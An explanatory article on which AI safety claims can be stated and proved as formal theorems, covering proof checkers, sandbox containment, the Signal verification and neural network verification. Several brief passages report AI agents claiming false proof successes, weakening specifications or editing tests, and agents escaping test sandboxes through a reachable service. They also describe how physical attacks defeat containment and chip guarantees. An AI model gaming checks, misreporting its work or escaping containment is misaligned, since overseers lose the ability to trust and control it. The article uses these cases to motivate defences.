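# Which AI alignment claims can be stated as formal theorems

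## What it takes to turn a safety claim into a theorem

Formal verification means writing a claim about a program or device as a mathematical statement and then proving it, usually with software that checks every step of the proof. Engineers have long used it on chip designs, compilers and cryptographic code. AI alignment is a younger field that tries to get AI systems to act as the people who build and use them intend. A claim about the code that keeps an AI system off the internet can be stated as a theorem, but there is not yet a generally accepted way to formally state that a system means no harm.

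A theorem is worth proving because it covers every input in its scope, including attacks no one has thought of yet, while testing covers only the inputs tried. Stating one requires specifying exactly what the system is, what it must do, and what the proof may assume.

### The parts of a formal claim

A theorem about a system's safety needs a mathematical object that represents the system, a property of that object, and a proof that the object has the property. The *specification* is the property written in a language with exact rules, and it defines what the system must or must not do.

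Take lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language that doubles as a tool for checking proofs. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reproduces one of its main theorems, which in ordinary notation comes to this:

decompress(compress(d, l)) = d, for every compression level l and every sequence of bytes d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte).

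The object here is the program itself, since a Lean program is already a mathematical function. More often the object is a mathematical model of the system, such as a state diagram or a set of equations, and the model can misrepresent the system. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) warned against treating the rounded numbers inside a neural network as exact real numbers, because he considers conclusions about the idealised network irrelevant to the one that runs.

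The property needs the same scrutiny. By itself, the equation above also holds for a program that leaves every file unchanged, because the equation has no condition on size. lean-zip has further theorems about the file format, but any proof establishes only the property as written, which may differ from what the writer intended.

### What the checker leaves on trust

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code. Most of it is complex code for finding proofs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users do not need to trust that code, because a small program called the kernel checks each step against the axioms and rules of the underlying logic and rejects any step that does not follow. A successful check therefore establishes that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms it uses. If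 someone defines integer multiplication incorrectly, the kernel will still accept theorems about "multiplication", but those theorems will be about a different operation.

A proof's *trusted base* is everything the proof takes for granted: the specification, the model of the machine or the world, the axioms, and the checker. In 2026, several of these failed publicly.

A Lean user can start by listing the axioms a theorem depends on, and Lean's reference manual says to expect only three standard ones. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, a security firm, 2026) presents a bogus proof whose list includes a fourth axiom, which adds Lean's compiler to the code that must be trusted.

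Lean's release note of 22 July 2026 reports a bug in the kernel itself that let a malicious program trick it into accepting any theorem. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. It exploited a different kernel bug, according to the official account quoted in skybrian's web forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report, but the bug had got past even the strictest recommended check, according to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not share the bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit it together with a separate bug in nanoda.

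A blogger tested lean-zip, a verified program, by having an AI agent attack it. He removed all the theorems from the agent's copy so that the agent would not know what it was attacking. In about 106 million runs on hostile input, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every Lean program relies. When a file header gives a size close to 2⁶⁴ bytes, the runtime adds 24 to it and the sum wraps round to a tiny number. The program then reads data into a buffer of about 23 bytes as if the buffer had the size given in the header. A crafted ZIP file of 156 bytes can trigger the error. The agent also crashed the archive parser, a part of lean-zip that nobody had proved anything about.

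Bugs in a kernel or a runtime are serious, but thousands of people share that software, and each fix benefits every later proof. A wrong specification belongs to one claim, and perhaps only one person will ever read it closely. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) uses the standard distinction between verification, which establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, and validation, which checks whether the statement captures the intended requirement. Its example is an October 2026 report by Anthropic and Theorem. The companies used the AI model Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash on inputs within stated bounds, and they noted that the guarantee depends on whether their specifications and machine models are adequate.

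### From the machine to the world

People usually want software to cause or prevent something in the world around it. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) shows how a statement about a machine can support a statement about its surroundings, using the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo.

The zoo's requirement, R, is that nobody enters without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. The controlling computer cannot enforce this directly because it cannot detect entries or make visitors insert coins. It can detect pushes and coins, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, so the specification, S, refers only to those events. For example, whenever the turnstile is unlocked and the number of pushes already equals the number of coins, the computer must lock it in under 760 milliseconds.

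Getting from S to R takes facts that hold whatever the software does. Every entry follows a push of its own. Nobody can push a locked barrier. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next. These are the domain assumptions, W for "world" (Jackson and Zave used the letter E, for "environment"). The whole scheme is then

W, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S together. The lock keeps pushes from exceeding coins, entries never exceed pushes, and so entries never exceed coins.

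Only that entailment is mathematics. A proof assistant can check it, and can separately check that a program meets S. W is a set of beliefs about steel and hydraulics, and seeing two pushes in a row without an entry between them would refute part of it. Zave later wrote that for requirements the environment is not the most important thing, "it is the only thing". Even the vocabulary has an informal basis, since Jackson and Zave start from "designations", which are careful plain-language descriptions that let a person recognise, for example, that a visitor has pushed the barrier halfway.

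An aviation accident in Warsaw is an example of a false W. A flight from Frankfurt touched down so lightly that its left landing gear did not compress far enough for the on-board computer to register a landing. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, came on about nine seconds late. A proof that the computer released them whenever the gear was compressed far enough would not have prevented the delay, because the plane was on the runway before the gear had compressed that far.

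### One server, four kinds of claim

Suppose a hospital lets a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs commands by itself, maintain the server that holds its patient records. Its managers might want to know that:

- (a) the sandbox, the code that fences the agent off from the network, permits connections to one address only;
- (b) for every request in a stated set, the agent's output contains no delete command;
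- (c) the hospital loses no record within 30 days;
- (d) the agent does not intend harm, and reports honestly what it did.

The sandbox claim is an *artefact claim*, one about the code or hardware that runs an AI system. The sandbox is an ordinary program, and the claim can be proved without assuming anything about the AI. *Containment Verification* (2026) sets out proofs of this type. They leave the model, its prompts and its training out of the trusted base because they allow for any action the model might choose. The trusted base does include the assumption that every effect on the outside passes through the interface the proof describes, which a forgotten second network cable would violate.

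Claim (b) is an *input-output claim*, meaning that a network's outputs stay within a stated set for every input in a stated set. Here, the claim is that f(x) is outside D for every x in X, where f is the trained network together with the rule that turns its numerical output into text, X is the set of requests, and D is the set of texts that contain a delete command. This is easy to state but hard to prove because f is so large. Hatfield-Dodds judged in 2024 that even a network of a few billion parameters was far larger than verification tools could usefully handle.

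The 30 days in claim (c) bring the hospital itself into the statement. This makes it an *outcome claim*, a claim about what happens in the world as a result of the system's outputs, and it needs all of W, S and R. S might require that the agent delete a record only after the backup system has confirmed a copy. W must then include the assumptions that staff can restore a confirmed copy, that no other program or person destroys it, and that no fire destroys both disks. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the agent's outputs change its surroundings. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proofs relying on such a model move the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

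Claim (d) is a *mental-state claim*, about what a system aims at, believes, values or honestly reports. The object is the same network as in (b), but there is no agreed property to prove of it. An engineer could substitute the exact property "the agent's report matches the server's log", but proving it would not establish honesty, because a report can match the log line by line and still mislead its reader about what mattered.

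### How a claim falls short

Claim (d) can't yet become a theorem because nobody can state it exactly in terms that others accept. Other claims have been stated exactly but not proved. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, was stated in 1859 and remains unproved. Claim (b) may remain unproved for a large network simply because of the network's size, and no single method can settle every question of this sort for programs in general.

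A claim can also have a valid proof and still not address the danger. The *relevance gap* is the difference between the property that was proved and the property people care about. Claim (b) is true of an agent that never deletes a record but overwrites every record with blanks. Claim (a) has a similar gap. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts how, during internal security tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a service they could reach from their sandboxes and used it to get onto the internet. If that service had been at the one permitted address, a theorem like (a) would have remained true throughout.

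The remedy depends on the failure. More computing power may help find a missing proof, but it won't help with a claim that nobody can state, and closing a relevance gap requires studying how the harm could come about.

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually does. A *hyperproperty* constrains how a system's possible runs relate to one another, for instance by requiring that changing one patient's diagnosis never changes what another patient sees on screen.

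"Safety" in this sense requires little. Jackson and Zave point out that one of their safety properties would remain true if no visitor ever pushed or entered, and an agent that does nothing satisfies (b). Their zoo therefore had a second requirement, that anyone who has paid can get in. No machine could strictly guarantee this, since a police cordon might block the way. They settled for a rule that the computer unlocks the barrier within 250 milliseconds of payment. This rule is exact and achievable, though a little weaker than what the zoo wanted.

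### Proofs from authors nobody has to trust

The question has become pressing because AI systems now produce research faster than people can read it. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of coding agents a scope and told them to make progress, and within weeks had work that they estimate would take them months to review. They also describe a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September 2026. About ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17. Mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote, partly to check whether the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

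A further difficulty in safety research is that the system whose safety is in doubt may have written the safety argument. A reader who has examined a theorem's statement and accepts its trusted base does not need to know who wrote the proof or why.

That holds only if the proof's author cannot change the statement or the checker. Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with code written to deceive, and recommends a tool called comparator for such cases. A person writes the statement in a trusted environment. According to the tool's documentation, any proof it accepts proves that same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. In his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Lean's chief architect Leo de Moura explains the caution by warning that agents trained by reinforcement "will exploit every shortcut".

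*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) expects agents to take shortcuts, such as weakening a specification until it is trivial, slipping in an axiom, editing the tests, exploiting a bug in the checker, or reporting successes that no check supports. It therefore allows a specification into the trusted base only through human review. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an agent writing proofs for two such libraries did claim false successes. The remedy was automatic gates that reject any change to the human-written contracts, and the paper concludes that rules work only when a machine enforces them.

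Under an arrangement like this, the hospital could state claim (a) formally, check that the statement matches what the managers want, and accept a proof from any source, including the agent on the server. It could not do this for claim (d), because it would have no formal statement to check or prove.

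## The view that proof belongs to code and hardware

One response to the hospital's problem is to apply formal proof to the programs and chips around a model and use other methods for the model's character.

This view relies on programs being exactly defined. A program's source code is written in a language with exact rules, and the chip's designer has documented what each instruction in its compiled form does to the processor. Nobody has to devise a mathematical substitute for a program, as they would for "harm" or "a lost record". A theorem about a program therefore describes its subject more closely than a theorem about a hospital or a mind could.

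Artefact claims can also cover models that do not exist yet. Write S for the sandbox, M for the model inside it and P for the set of permitted actions. A containment theorem then has the form

for every model M and every input x: actions(S, M, x) ⊆ P

A company can therefore retrain the model every month, or swap it for a more capable one, and the proof still holds. A theorem about M itself would need a new proof each time.

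### What there is to prove around a model

Besides the sandbox, a company might want theorems about its model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because whoever copies them has the model. An access-control theorem would state that no process can read the weights without holding a particular key. Greenblatt, in *Preventing Model Exfiltration with Upload Limits* (2024), proposed a cruder measure, a cap on how much data can leave the data centre. If the weights take up N bytes and the cap is k bytes a day, a thief needs at least N/k days. Stealing one terabyte under a cap of one gigabyte a day takes 1,000 days. The thief can shorten this by compressing the weights, so N has to be the smallest size at which a copy is still worth stealing. But the code that counts outgoing bytes is short, and proving it correct requires no understanding of what the bytes mean.

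An *inference engine* is the program that runs the weights on an input. Its operator might claim that it computes the declared function f and does not substitute a cheaper model. Stating f takes care because computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Engines add long lists of numbers in whatever order suits the workload, so the specification has to fix the order or allow a range of results.

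The operator can attach a proof to each answer instead of proving the engine correct once. The operator publishes h, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, and for an input x and answer y proves that there are weights w with fingerprint h such that f(w, x) = y. The customer can check this without seeing w. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced such proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and each proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. That is much too slow for a conversation, but it might do for spot checks.

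### Two early proofs and their price

Klein and colleagues finished the best-known early proof of this kind in 2009. They proved that the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, has no behaviour that its specification rules out. The work took about 20 person-years, including building the necessary tools first.

CompCert, Xavier Leroy's verified C compiler, took about six person-years of work. Its main theorem is that the compiled program does only what the source program permits. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and a range of other C compilers on randomly generated programs. They found that the other compilers silently produced wrong code, but they found errors in CompCert only in parts that the proof did not cover.

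So the method worked, but it took more work than most projects could manage. In 2026 the amount of work fell sharply. In a talk that June, the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, gave the example of Ilya Sergey, who verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days with help from Claude (Lean FRO, 2026). He estimated that it would have taken five to six months without AI. He still had to supply the new proof strategies himself.

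### Signal, down to the machine code

The most ambitious result so far concerns the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents at Google DeepMind had verified the protocol's core protections down to individual machine instructions. The technical paper, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), covers libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation.

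Two phones using the protocol first agree on a secret through a handshake called PQXDH, which works even when the recipient is offline. A mechanism called the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as messages go back and forth. The team proved that the handshake keeps the secret private and that the two parties are talking to each other. They also proved *forward secrecy*, meaning that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and *post-compromise security*, meaning that the conversation becomes private again after an intruder loses access.

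Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the team set the scope and wrote instructions for agents in different roles. Before proving anything about Signal, the agents wrote Lean definitions of the AArch64 instruction set (the one in most phones), its registers and memory, and the way a Linux process runs.

*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a DeepMind post saying that researchers then used a mix of models to translate Signal's security goals into Lean, and that human experts reviewed every specification. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Chaudhuri explained this division of labour to *Wired* by saying he did not want AI to set both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be sitting an exam it had written itself.

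Agents running on Gemini Carbon, a Google model, then wrote the proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel could check it against the approved specification. About 1.2 million lines of proof concern the protocol itself, and another 5.3 million show that the compiled program does what the protocol prescribes. Together, they show that the security properties hold for both the design and the binary, the file of instructions that the processor executes. Because the proof is about the binary, it does not depend on the compiler being correct. CompCert had addressed the same concern by verifying the compiler.

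Finally, the agents audited the result and marked one per cent of it for people to recheck. The project took four weeks.

The kernel checks the six million lines, so people only have to read the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions on which everything else rests. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, asks who is going to read six million lines, given that a paperback has about 10,000. By his measure, the part people have to read is about two and a half paperbacks long, which is a lot of dense reading but possible.

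To test whether the specifications were too weak, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. These proofs are better evidence than a failure to prove security, which might only mean that the agents had not searched long enough. The test shows that the specifications exclude two bugs that the team chose and already knew about, but not that they exclude every mistake that matters.

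Chaudhuri and colleagues write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They report that most of their effort went into specifications.

DeepMind did not disclose what the project cost, according to Xataka, and the project benefited from earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation. The forum post *please measure verification burden* argues that people who design security schemes for AI need such figures, because without them some will rely on proofs they cannot afford and others will rule out proofs that would have been cheap. The post also separates the cost of a first proof from the cost of maintaining it. The maintenance cost matters for libsignal because the theorem covers one binary for one kind of machine, and each new release is a different binary.

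### Where the trusted base ends

The Signal proofs assume that the basic cryptographic operations satisfy their contracts, as Libnanews' *Signal* points out. This involves two assumptions. One is that the code for each operation computes the function in the published standard. Other proofs can remove this assumption. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* presents CryptoProver, the system whose agent had to be kept from claiming false successes, and applies it to Curve25519-dalek, a library from a family of code on which Signal relies. The library's developers had needed three people and five months for their own proof. CryptoProver built an independent proof without changing the executable code, but in a different proof language from DeepMind's, so the two results cannot be combined directly.

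The other assumption is that the functions themselves are hard to break, and no one knows how to prove that. Cryptographers work around the problem by proving a bound, usually of the form

attacker's advantage against the protocol ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

Here each ε is the best advantage that an attacker with similar resources could gain against one component. The theorem guarantees that the protocol adds no weakness of its own, but not that the numbers on the right are small. The label "post-quantum" also applies to only part of what PQXDH does. The protocol protects the secrecy of messages against a future quantum computer, but its authentication of the two parties still depends on an older assumption that a large enough quantum computer would break.

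The proof checker is also part of the trusted base, and the kernel bugs of summer 2026 prompted an effort to verify checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs with a proof of its own correctness. People turned to it in November 2026, when Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner is less worried than some of his colleagues about agents that cheat. He has not yet seen one exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

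Wrong specifications have caused more friction. In February 2026, the companies Symbolic Software and Cryspen fell out publicly over bugs that Symbolic Software had reported in Cryspen's verified cryptographic code, some of them in the specification itself. Both companies have something to sell or promote in this field, so it helps to look at what each has claimed to prove.

Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that run automatically whenever Signal's engineers change the code, and that raise an error if a change might, for example, make the program crash. The company says the proofs cover only the core of one new component and that verifying all of Signal's code is "still some distance away". Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026) announces that the firm's tool can verify a model of an earlier version of the Signal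 protocol against an active attacker. The firm acknowledges that rival tools have done this for years. Because the tool checks a model of the protocol, it would not detect a programming error in libsignal.

Both claims are correct, but a customer who hears only the word "verified" could misunderstand them. A bug outside the proved part leaves the theorem true, though it may make the product's advertising look misleading. A bug in the specification does more damage, because the proof then shows only that the system meets a faulty specification.

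### When the chip breaks the rules

Every proof about a program assumes something about memory. If m is the content of memory and the program writes the value v at address a, then every other address a′ keeps what it had:

write(m, a, v)(a′) = m(a′) whenever a′ ≠ a

Kim and colleagues showed in 2014 that, on ordinary memory chips, a program can alter data at an address it has no permission to access. These chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed tightly together. Rapidly accessing one row many thousands of times disturbs the charge in neighboring rows until some bits flip. In 2015, researchers at Google used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to take full control of a Linux computer.

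The same attack could defeat a sandbox with a flawless proof. The theorem would still hold for a machine whose memory obeys the equation, but the real machine's memory would not. AI hardware is also vulnerable. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card, and a single flip in a neural network's weights cut its accuracy from about 80 per cent to below 1 per cent.

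Similarly, a theorem that a function returns the right answer usually doesn't cover how long the function takes. An attacker who measures that time may be able to work out a secret key.

Engineers can shift some of this burden onto the hardware's design. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) reports machine-checked security proofs for the full instruction set of Morello, a prototype from the chip designer Arm. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is a number that gives a location in memory. Morello can replace it with an unforgeable *capability*, which also records the bounds of the region its holder may use. Proving security before manufacture was important because a flaw in the instruction set would appear in every chip that implements it and would probably be impossible to repair. But the proofs cover only the instruction set's specification. To compare actual processors with it,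 the team generated test suites from the specification, which check only the cases they contain.

### Chips that enforce limits

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro proposed going much further, with *provably compliant hardware* that operates only as a formally stated contract allows. Such a chip might stop working outside a given region, or after a given date unless it receives a new cryptographic permit. It could require a proof that a program meets the contract before running it. A protective enclosure would detect tampering and erase the chip's keys. Powerful AI systems might find the proofs, whether or not those systems are trusted.

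*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes an engineering plan for part of this. A secure enclosure would hold the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor", which would monitor how the owner uses the chip. Outsiders could audit the processor's design. This would let an exporting country permit some uses of a chip and block others after it is sold.

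Parts of such a scheme make good theorems. Suppose the rule is that the chip performs no calculation after time t without a valid permit. Engineers can write this as a property of the chip's circuits and firmware, and tools for proving such properties already exist. But the proof depends on the chip's clock being right, and an owner with a laboratory might slow the clock down.

Claims about a chip's location have a firmer basis. If a chip answers a server's challenge within T seconds, it can be no further from the server than cT/2, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres. Network delays can only make the chip seem further away, so the bound still holds on a slow connection. It fails if someone has extracted the chip's secret key and put it in a different device closer to the server.

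In both cases the theorem is sound, but the attack violates its physical assumptions. This may be tolerable for software in a guarded data centre. Export limits are a harder case because they are meant to restrain the chip's owner, who can take the chip apart.

### What a perfect container leaves out

All these theorems could be true of a system that gives terrible advice. Suppose the hospital's agent also drafts discharge letters, and one of them recommends ten times the right dose. The theorems still hold, because the letter goes to the one permitted address in the permitted format, and the engine computed exactly the declared function. Tom's Hardware makes a similar point about Signal, whose proof covers the encryption library and would probably not reveal a doctored app that copied messages before encrypting them.

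Defenders of containment can accept this. They claim that the theorem limits the damage whatever the model's goals are. If P contains no action that deletes a backup, the agent cannot delete one out of malice, by mistake, or because someone has tricked it. Agents left their test environments several times in 2026, so this protection would be useful even to people who think the model's goals are good.

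The protection it gives depends on P, because each action that makes the agent useful also gives it a way to do harm. Computer code and medical advice are especially difficult cases, because they take effect through people or machines outside the sandbox. The managers can prove that the agent's only output is text on a doctor's screen, but to prove that the patient is safe, they would also need to know which texts the agent will produce and what the doctor will do with them.

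## The view that a network's outputs can be proved safe on bounded inputs

To find out which texts the agent will produce, the managers would need theorems about the trained network itself. Researchers have been proving such theorems for about a decade, mostly about networks far smaller than a language model. These are input-output claims, and they have the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs.

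Supporters of this approach point out that the network f is a fixed formula once training ends. The formula is long, but it consists of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions. A program can work out what each of these does to a whole range of numbers at once, without anyone having to understand why the network works.

Most of the research concerns *local robustness*. X is the set of images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each colour value, and Y is the set of outputs that give the photograph its correct label. If ε = 2/255, each value can move up or down by at most two of the usual 255 brightness steps, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has up to 5³⁰⁷² variants. A proof can cover all of these variants, which are too many to test individually.

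### How a verifier bounds a network

Many networks consist of layers of simple units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and the unit is "active" when z is positive. Here is a network with two of them:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with x₁ and x₂ both between 0 and 1

The method that needs the least computation to bound y, *interval bounds*, tracks only the lowest and highest values that each quantity could take. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose. One difference is always the negative of the other, so the two units are never active together, but interval bounds don't track that relationship.

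*Splitting* finds the true maximum by treating the cases separately. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Since y = 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the true maximum is 1.

A *linear relaxation* costs more than intervals and less than splitting. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. When z lies between −1 and 1, for instance, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. With z standing for x₁ − x₂, this gives

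y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

The z terms cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, still refer to the inputs. Here the relaxation happens to find the exact answer. It does worse after the addition of a third unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), although the true maximum stays at 1:

| Method | Upper bound with two units | Upper bound with three units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval bounds | 2 | 3 |
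| Linear relaxation | 1 | 2 |
| Relaxation, after splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 1.5 |
| Splitting on every unit | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the safety requirement were "the output never exceeds 1.6". Intervals and the plain relaxation would both fail to prove this for the three-unit network, even though it is true, but one split would be enough. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues call methods like these two *incomplete* because they can raise false alarms, though they never miss a violation. A *complete* method always reaches the right answer if it has enough time. The best current tools combine the two approaches. They compute a relaxation, split a unit if the bound is too loose, and repeat on each half.

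### How the cases multiply

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

In practice, verifiers avoid most of these splits. If the bounds show that a unit's input is always positive or always negative on X, the unit never switches and needs no split. Enlarging X makes more units switch, which is one reason proofs about small changes to an image are much easier than proofs about large ones.

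Probably no verification method will be fast on every network. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method for solving these problems that is always fast. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

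The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the choice breaks this clause and 0 if it satisfies it. The network has one such unit for each clause and a few more to reject inputs other than 0 and 1, so it has an input with no broken clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could verify every network quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

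This hardness result concerns the worst case, which involves networks built to encode logic problems. Networks trained to recognise road signs are not built that way, so how hard they are to verify has to be tested by experiment.

### From aircraft to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues tried their algorithm, Reluplex, on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had trained 45 networks to replace a lookup table of about two gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn. In one property, X contains the situations in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and Y excludes the advice "clear of conflict".

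The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. VNN-COMP is an annual contest that runs verifiers on shared problems under a time limit. In July 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, taking less than two minutes on each.

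The contest has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 questions in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Some of its results were:

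| Problem set | Parameters per network | Property | Settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice stays acceptable over a range of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | A sentence keeps its class when reworded | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
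| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

The 94 per cent figure slightly overstates the field's progress, because safeNLP supplies almost a third of the questions and its networks are tiny. Without safeNLP, the figure is 91 per cent. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The winner settled every question about VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of those about transformers a thousand times smaller. Some of the VGGNet-16 questions allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are harder to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds on such products are loose. The people who set the transformer questions had also removed the easy ones.

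Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but this may not be a breakthrough. The question setters had also discarded images for which they could find a counterexample, so a wrong "safe" answer would probably go unnoticed. Ten of ACT's answers on other problems were marked wrong.

Any of these verifiers could give wrong answers. A small kernel that anyone can inspect checked the Signal proofs, but most of these verifiers are large programs whose positive results nobody rechecks. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The second-place tool, which its makers wrote with Claude Code in two months, had none. For now, users have to trust the verifier itself, but Ladner and colleagues want future entrants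 to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding, which Hatfield-Dodds raised as an objection to the whole approach, remains a partial problem because many verifiers ignore it. A counterexample close to the boundary of Y can appear or vanish depending on the software that runs the network. In 2026 the organisers fixed one version of that software as the reference, which made the results repeatable but did not guarantee that they hold for other versions. The tool PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding rarely matters for a property that holds by a wide margin.

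A more basic problem is that networks which are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. One set of problems in the contest used networks trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of these networks labelled 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label robust at ε = 2/255 for 66.0 per cent. At ε = 8/255, the figures for a similar network were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks label more than 95 per cent of these images correctly, but without a proof of robustness.

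### Certificates that come from sampling

In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a method that ignores the formula and only runs the network. *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to an image many times and takes the label that the network most often gives to the noisy copies. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label comes up with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then no change to the image of length less than

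R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all the colour values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is therefore about 1.16.

The formula is a theorem, but p is estimated from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set in advance. The certificate also applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, but the method works on networks of any size. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the three researchers built a classifier that was correct and certified for 49 per cent of test images against changes of length up to 0.5. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of an image, a change of length 0.5 moves each value by only about a third of one brightness step.

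### What people have proved about language models

A language model generates its response one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to probabilities it computes. A claim about its output is therefore usually a claim about the probability that its response to a prompt x falls in Y.

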